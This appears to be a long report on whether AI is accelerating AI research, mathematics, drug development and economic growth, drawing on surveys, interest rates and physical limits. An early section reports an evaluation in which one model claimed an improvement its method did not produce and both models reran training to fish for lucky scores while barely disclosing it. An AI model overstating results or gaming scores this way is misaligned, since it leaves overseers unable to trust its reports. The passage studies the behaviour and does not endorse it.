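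Speed contests, in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible, demand more originality. METR's 2026 review of one such contest, for a small language model called NanoGPT, found that four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 were each credited to an AI agent and a person, and that the agents' contributions were relatively shallow. Newer models may do better. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar image-recognition contest, Anthropic's Fable 5 introduced new ideas, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by trimming the length of training.

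Many researchers expect AI to fall short in "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic tested Claude's taste on difficult moments from its own research sessions. Claude's choice of next step was as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI does much worse in tests that give it a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one it has never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method, which seems to copy older techniques, achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for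 slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did better but still fell short of its result, so the difficulty was in carrying out a good idea as well as having one.

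Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents even more freedom in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (July 2026). They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they abandoned their most ambitious aims on the first day, and each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. Their automated reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

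Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both this test and Epoch AI's compared the AI's work with a finished human project that somebody had thought worth writing up. Many human projects fail, and an ordinary researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have invented a method as good as the published one either. A fairer test would have human experts attempt the same tasks as the AI, with the same time and computing power.

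The poor results may also soon be out of date, since Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. But much of the difference between the tests' results probably comes from the tasks. Choosing a good next step is easier than noticing, after three days of work, that the whole approach is wrong. A company might not need AI that can notice this. If one attempt in fifty succeeded, thousands of cheap attempts could still be valuable, as long as people could find the good ones quickly. Write-ups that exaggerate results make that harder, because somebody has to check every result.

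### Data that would settle more

Historical estimates of r come from a period when people did the research and chips became more plentiful. Company figures show how much staff use AI but not what would have happened without it. A controlled test can show that AI is able to do a certain kind of work, but not whether that work was limiting a laboratory's progress. Combining these sources doesn't supply the missing information, which is how AI developers divide their research between people, experiments and AI.

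Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research budgets goes to running AI for research. Knowing that share would improve two of their three estimates. Total research effort is a weighted average of its inputs, so the shares are needed to estimate r, and they also help to estimate how much an increase in AI capability adds to research. According to 2023 data, one more point on the capabilities index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Even at 30%, each point would add 15% to research effort only once AI accounted for about half of all research spending.

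OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Such use is no longer a trivial part of the budget, but it is probably far below half, because experiments take so much computing power.

Spending shares reflect what companies believe about the value of each input, so experiments would be better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover, which would directly test whether thinking can replace running experiments. This would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

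The most useful evidence for the 15% threshold would be a randomised trial of two successive models. A company could give some of its teams the newest model and the rest the previous one, then compare their progress after a few months. Opus 4.8 is one index point ahead of Opus 4.7, so a trial of those two would have measured the missing number directly.

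## Effects visible so far in science and the economy

People disagree about how much AI has sped up its own development, but its effect on mathematics is obvious. Famous problems were solved far faster in late 2026 than ever before. Drug development and the wider economy have changed far less; they depend much more on physical work and on people changing how they do things.

### The jump in mathematics

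djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the 32 outnumber all the solutions from 1992 to 2025. Ranking by mentions favours old and famous problems, so the total doesn't come from easy questions that nobody had bothered to answer.

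*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an older study by AI Impacts, gives a sense of the normal pace. It followed conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half remained open after 100 years. At that rate, about two problems on a list of 100 would be resolved every three years. If a third of the remaining problems were resolved every six months instead, half the list would be resolved within eleven months. The comparison is rough, because Wikipedia's conjectures are not a random sample and the two lists differ.

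The largest batch of results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it attempted, and proved special cases of another 27% of the 372. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, probably less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

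Recent work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly the limits of AI in mathematics moved. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a strip, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Until October, nobody had ruled out zeros in a band of any fixed width. OpenAI's model then ruled them out in the outer quarter of the strip. djbinder recounts that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the whole hypothesis with internal Claude models.

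### Why mathematics suits AI

Mathematics suits AI about as well as any field does. Open problems are already stated precisely, so a model doesn't have to find a question worth studying, a task agents did badly at in open-ended AI research. The work doesn't need a laboratory. If a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every line, so a 94% failure rate is tolerable because people don't have to read most of the failed attempts.

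A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that somebody translated the original question correctly into formal language. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a public website, Left to Solve, where volunteers' agents sometimes produced valid proofs of badly stated problems. Many of the site's other problems were obscure questions about number sequences. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

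We can't tell from this whether mathematics will keep accelerating. At the recent pace, djbinder's list would be empty in a little over a year, and the hardest problems will presumably be solved last. New problems may also become scarcer. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that mathematicians used to come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones. If AI settles the old ones without that struggle, the burst could partly come from using up, once, a stock of questions that people had accumulated over a century. AI that could also pose good questions would remove this limit.

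### Solutions and understanding

Many mathematicians object to measuring their field by solved problems. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that the real aim is understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. Over 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

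Mathematicians valued solutions to famous problems because they usually required a new method, which others could then use elsewhere. Existing methods had failed on these problems, so a count of solutions was a fair guide to new ideas. If a model can solve a problem by a route that nobody learns from, the solution adds to the count but may not add a new idea. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the medallists fear that AI companies will close lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques or questions. Peter Woit of Columbia University complains in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI exploited a weakness in how mathematicians earn credit.

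Some evidence counts against the bleakest version of this. A counterexample can settle a question without explaining much, but only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples. djbinder found that about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October paper on the Riemann strip mostly combined two existing methods, but four other papers in the same release built on it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, adds in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the standard of understanding has always shifted. People already accept proofs that are too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups.

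The medallists' point matters for economic growth mainly through whether the new results lead to practical uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but the speedup is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all the papers would find uses for some of them. That would take people time. AI might do it instead, and technology could then advance even as human understanding, which the medallists care about, fell behind.

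### Drugs that still need patients

AI should help less in sciences that depend more on experiment. Physics is somewhere in the middle, since theorists can hand their calculations to AI, but physicists need measurements to decide between two consistent theories. Drug development is close to the experimental extreme, because nobody can prove that a molecule is safe and effective without giving it to people.

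The design stage of drug development has become shorter. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024), this took about 18 months instead of the usual several years.

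Testing the molecule took much longer. Insilico chose it in early 2021, and Xu and colleagues published the results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients more than four years later, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). Patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but only 18 people took that dose, and regulators normally require much larger trials before approving a drug.

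Suppose a drug takes five years to design and eight to test. Cutting design to one year would shorten the total from 13 years to nine, and even instant design would still leave eight years of testing. Companies could test more molecules at once, but each trial needs its own patients, doctors and money.

AI could help more by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mostly tests safety, 80% to 90% of the time, well above the industry's usual rate. They judged the pass rate of about 40% in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, to be no better than usual, though the sample was small.

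According to the trade group BIO, the usual pass rate for the first phase was 52% between 2011 and 2020, and about 8% of drugs that entered trials were eventually approved. If the first-phase pass rate rose to 85% and the later rates stayed the same, about 13% would be approved. So AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that behave like drugs, while knowing which biological process to target is still the harder problem. Predicting that better would help more than designing molecules faster, because a failed second phase wastes years. But finding out which predictions are right also takes trials, so they will probably improve slowly too.

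### Little change in the economy

Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change the steady growth of American incomes for long. Charles Jones, cited in Conversable Economist, observes that the computer on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet this increase has had no lasting effect on the growth rate.

US productivity growth was unremarkable as AI use spread rapidly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in mid-2025 that output per hour had grown by 1.8% a year since late 2019, a little faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but slower than the 2.1% average since 1947. The quarterly figures are very noisy. For example, they showed productivity falling in the first quarter of 2025 and rising at an annual rate of more than 3% in the second.

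About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Most businesses are small, so probably more than a quarter of workers are at a business that uses AI. But the survey figures count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped rising.

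Given these numbers, even a useful technology would be hard to detect in growth data. If the businesses that use AI produce a quarter of all output, and AI makes them 4% more productive, total output rises by 1%. Spread over two years, that adds half a percentage point to annual growth, which is less than the normal variation in the data.

### Lag, mismeasurement or bottlenecks

The economic benefits of AI may be delayed because companies need time to retrain staff, reorganise work and decide what to trust an AI agent with. They bear the costs of these changes before they see the benefits. Computers followed this pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then roughly doubled for about a decade from 1995 before falling back.

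If lag is the main explanation, productivity growth should pick up over the next few years even if AI stops improving, starting with computing, publishing and other industries that adopted early. Firms that already use AI heavily should be well ahead of their competitors. McKinsey's flat 37% is mild evidence against the lag explanation, because better models and more experience should have raised it. But profit is a poor test, because when every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition tends to turn the gains into lower prices for customers.

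Output may already be growing faster than the statistics show. National accounts generally value research at what it costs, because most of it has no market price. A theorem that a model proves for $1,000 therefore adds less to measured output than the same theorem proved by a mathematician paid for a year's work. Measured output also largely leaves out improvements in health, and Timothy Taylor suggests on Conversable Economist that AI's contribution to health or clean energy might matter more to people than its effect on growth.

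On this view, official growth would stay near 2% while people lived longer or got better services for the same money, and later revisions would raise the figures for these years. But if true growth were 10% a year and the statistics showed 2%, output after five years would be 46% higher than recorded, and people would surely notice. An error of half a percentage point or one point a year is much easier to believe, but it is too small to hide anything like explosive growth.

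**Bottlenecks.** Tasks that AI can't do may limit the gains from those it can, as in the growth models with weak links. The contrast between mathematics and drugs fits this explanation best. AI made an enormous difference in mathematics, where a computer can check the work, but only a modest one in drug development, where patients have to take a pill for 12 weeks. If this explanation is right, the gap between such fields will widen, and total growth will stay close to its old rate for some time even after nearly every company uses AI.

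Lag and bottlenecks can be told apart by looking at the heaviest users of AI. If lag is the problem, a company that has fully adopted AI should already be several times as productive, whereas with bottlenecks it should be very fast at some tasks but only somewhat faster overall. AI developers are the heaviest users, and Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer without yet doubling the pace of its research, which looks more like a bottleneck. Lag probably still explains more for the typical business, which has barely started using AI.

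Late adoption and bottlenecks also interact, so their effects may be hard to separate over the next few years. A modest rise in productivity growth, to 2.5% or 3%, would fit either late adoption or a bottleneck that AI was gradually easing. Growth well above that would be hard to explain by adoption alone, since the adoption of computers never produced it. New medicines will be a slow indicator, because a molecule that AI designed in 2026 would normally finish its trials in the 2030s.

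## Expert surveys, forecasters and market prices

Productivity statistics may take years to show whether AI is accelerating growth. Meanwhile, some researchers have asked people who study AI or the economy what they expect, and others have tried to infer investors' expectations from interest rates. Most experts surveyed expect AI to improve greatly, but few expect explosive economic growth.

### Growth forecasts under rapid AI progress

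For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups about the future of the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

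Respondents first forecast growth given everything they believed, then forecast it again for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

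An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, so respondents couldn't assume that AI would be too expensive to use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Every group thought the rapid scenario was the least likely.

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth. The AI experts are the company staff and policy researchers combined.

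| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These forecasts are moderate, even for rapid AI progress. If the economy grew 3.5% a year for 25 years, it would end up 27% larger than if it grew 2.5% a year. At 30% a year, it would reach 700 times its present size. Economists also gave a high estimate, which they thought growth had only a one in ten chance of exceeding. Their median high estimate for the late 2040s was 7%, even assuming that AI had overtaken people at most tasks by 2030. The AI experts' high estimate was 9.3%. Several of the growth models produce double-digit growth with much less capable AI.

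To explain their forecasts, economists cited the effects of earlier technologies, slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and possible shortages of infrastructure. The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it, so slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030. It is a weaker reason to expect little in the late 2040s, when companies would have had almost twenty years to adopt AI that cost no more than their staff. Expecting 3.5% growth then means expecting severe bottlenecks or lasting restrictions.

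Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from differing views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from differing views of the pace of AI progress. So even if the experts all agreed on how fast AI would improve, their growth forecasts would remain far apart.

Medians don't show the most extreme answers. One superforecaster in the survey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Medians also don't show small chances of enormous growth in one person's forecast. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance of 2.5% annual growth for twenty years and a 10% chance of 30% annual growth. In the median outcome, the economy grows to 1.6 times its starting size, but the probability-weighted average is about 20 times its starting size.

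The sample has weaknesses too. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

### When experts expect human-level AI

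Forecasts of when AI will match people are more dramatic, and the predicted dates have moved earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

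The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. The experts' overall probability would reach 50% only in the late 2050s, because they saw a 20% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive this century.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. If AI counts as transformative when its impact at least matches agriculture's, these add up to roughly a one in three chance of transformative AI by 2040. That is too small a chance to change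 a median growth forecast, which may partly explain why experts can take transformative AI seriously and still forecast growth of 2.5% or 3%.

The research group AI Impacts has the longest series of such surveys. It asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, they saw a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In the newest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date was 2042. Over eight years, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18.

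The same researchers give much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 they put the chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116 at 50%. In the newest round the date was 2098, 56 years after the date for tasks. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the two answers can't both be right. AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference. At the least, it means no single date from these surveys deserves much trust, although both dates have moved closer to the present.

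Definitions are a similar problem in a smaller survey from October 2026. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

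### Expectations of an intelligence explosion

A few studies have asked about AI that speeds up AI research. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 researchers judged an argument close to I. J. Good's. It held that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Roughly half gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly right. The question assumed that AI was already doing the research, so the answers can't be used to estimate when AI would reach that point.

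METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey with a nearer deadline. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With groups this small, replacing a couple of participants could have changed either median considerably. A threefold speed-up for two years is also much milder than an intelligence explosion.

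*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) explores the reasons behind such estimates through interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They included seven people then working at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

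The most common doubt, raised in 11 interviews, was about computing power. Five people mentioned data. Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because producing many ideas is easy. A later test by Epoch AI suggests that carrying out a good idea can also be difficult.

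Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail, though they also mentioned that firm believers often leave universities to join them. Sceptics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. A professor said academics face the opposite pressure: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

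Both explanations are plausible, so an expert's employer is a poor guide to who is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their participants through personal contacts, so the study is better evidence of the range of arguments than of how many researchers hold each view.

Several of those interviewed said that successes in mathematics and the discovery of new algorithms would change their minds, and AI has since achieved both. However, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on an expert workshop, found that disagreements about automated AI research rest on different assumptions, which new data may not settle. For example, people who expect human judgement to become the bottleneck can see rapid progress in coding as what should happen before the slowdown, while those who expect an explosion can see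 the same progress as its first stage. Their predictions differ only once AI takes over most of the remaining work.

### How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked sooner, and most of them were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

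Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026, its experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR measured 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models before the survey had even closed.

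The largest errors were about famous mathematics problems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

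This record is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to arrive earlier than the median survey answer. But the missed forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, assumed it would partly return to the older trend. That one mistake would make forecasts too low on almost every test.

The record is much less informative about economic output. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and that they were right. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, which makes it more puzzling that the world has changed so little.

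A benchmark score measures what AI can do on a chosen set of tasks. For AI to affect economic output, companies also have to use it for work that matters, and other tasks must not limit the gains. A forecaster who is wrong about benchmark scores can still be right about how companies will use AI and whether other tasks will limit the gains.

Revenue comes closer to measuring economic value, because customers have to find AI worth paying for. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July. That is about a third of 1% of US GDP, and it could double three times and still be under 3%. Revenue also differs from the increase in output, because companies may pay for AI tools that do little for their productivity, and people may gain a lot from free chatbots without adding to revenue.

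Correcting for past errors about AI's abilities would hardly change the economists' growth forecasts. If Todd's results persuaded every economist in the Karger survey that the rapid scenario was certain, but their views about its effects stayed the same, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. Explosive growth would require them to be badly wrong about the effects of such AI as well. They may be, since nobody has seen an economy in which machines surpass people at most tasks, but nobody can check their forecast of those effects until one exists.

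### What interest rates imply about explosive growth

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish relied on this incentive in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices reflect all available information. They argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction.

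People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save and would rather borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead by then have little reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so interest rates rise. A standard formula combines the two effects:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption per person

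Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone twice as rich cares half as much about another dollar. With that γ, impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate would be 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth instead, the rate would be 31%.

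In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid about 2.5% a year. If the formula is even roughly right, investors are not confident that either explosive growth or extinction will come before those bonds mature. Share prices are a less clear test. Explosive growth should raise companies' profits, but high interest rates make future profits worth less today, and the largest profits might go to companies that do not yet exist.

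Interest rates are much weaker evidence about smaller probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, by the time a thirty-year bond repays, its owner will be dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is then worth about 30% less to a buyer, and an extra 1.2 percentage points of interest a year would make up for that. A 10% chance would add about 0.35 points, a 50% chance 2.3 points and a 90% chance 8 points. In the newest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power. If every investor saw a 10% chance of this within thirty years, interest rates would rise by no more than about a third of a point.

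Other causes easily move rates by that much. The real rate on the same thirty-year bonds was slightly below zero in late 2021. Within a year, before ChatGPT existed, it rose by more than two percentage points, mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Government deficits and the share of people saving for retirement also affect rates. AI companies can push rates up by borrowing heavily to build data centres, even if lenders expect nothing more than a good business. So interest rates are fairly strong evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is nearly certain, but very weak evidence against investors giving it a 10% or 30% chance.

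It is also unclear how well interest rates would reflect such beliefs. Pension funds and insurers hold many long-term bonds because they have promised to make payments decades from now, whatever they think of AI. A trader who thinks rates are too low can bet on a rise, but may have to keep paying for the bet for years before other traders agree. Someone who expects extinction couldn't collect winnings after it happened. They could gain by borrowing to spend more now, but few people can borrow much for that purpose.

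The formula also treats everyone as sharing in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs, and don't expect a share of the gains, should save more, which would push rates down. If enough people thought this way, rates could stay near 2.5% even if many investors expected an economic upheaval.

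## Physical limits and the time it takes to build and test

Whether or not forecasters and investors are right about explosive growth, energy, materials and the laws of physics limit how large output can eventually become, and construction and testing limit how quickly it gets there. Even if the limits on output are centuries away, a five-year wait for a gas turbine slows growth this decade.

### Energy and waste heat

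Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from sunlight, roughly 120,000 terawatts. If energy use rose in step with output, it would equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 380 years at 2.3% annual growth, or in about 33 years at 30%.

Nuclear fusion or some other source might supply more energy than sunlight does, but it would also heat the planet, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly collect energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, whereas reactors and fossil fuels add heat. The Earth can lose this extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use keeps growing, waste heat will boil water at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years,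 whatever the source of the energy. If energy use grew by 30% a year, this would take about 35 years.

Serious warming would begin much earlier. If humanity used 60 times as much energy as now, and none of it came from sunlight, waste heat would add about 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs. Even without carbon emissions, that would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would probably more than double the warming. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach this level in 16 years.

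Output can grow faster than energy use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that faster growth due to AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because most of the extra output would be in services that need little energy. The IEA also reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But making steel or moving a load takes a minimum amount of energy, so efficiency can't improve forever. A tenfold improvement in efficiency across the whole economy would delay reaching the 6,000-fold limit by about 100 years at 2.3% growth, but by less than nine years at 30%.

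Moving industry into space would help much more. Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing all the Sun's energy would allow about a billion times as much computing as using only the energy available on Earth. A billionfold increase takes about 900 years at 2.3% annual growth and 80 years at 30%. The waste heat would also stay away from Earth, unless people sent the energy back here to use.

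### Why even 2% growth must end

Expanding into space can postpone the end of growth but not prevent it. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that 2% annual growth would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

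Economic value can grow without more material, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. But another 1,200 years of 2% growth would multiply the value each atom has to support by 20 billion, and it is hard to imagine what could be worth that much.

Karnofsky concludes that the present growth rate is temporary, and that people should take stagnation, explosion and collapse seriously. His argument is convincing about the next ten thousand years, but we can infer little from it about the next hundred, because 2% growth could continue for many centuries before reaching the physical limit. An economy that doubled every year would reach it within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20 years.

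Computing also has physical limits. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum called Landauer's limit. Based on figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, a server with eight current AI chips does about 30 million billion operations a second on roughly 12 kilowatts. Each operation therefore uses over 100 million times Landauer's limit for one bit, but it also erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of a millionfold improvement in chip technology is plausible. If chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year, as computing power per dollar has, a millionfold gain would take 34 years. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one. Signals also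 can't travel more than 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, which limits how fast distant parts of a large computer can work together.

### Power plants and grid connections

AI companies are nowhere near these ultimate limits, but they already have to wait for electricity. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is growth of about 16% a year, but the total would still be less than 1% of the energy humanity uses. The IEA says that slow grid connections and shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment are holding data centres back. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies plan far more capacity than the grids can now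 support, and the IEA expects they won't build all of it.

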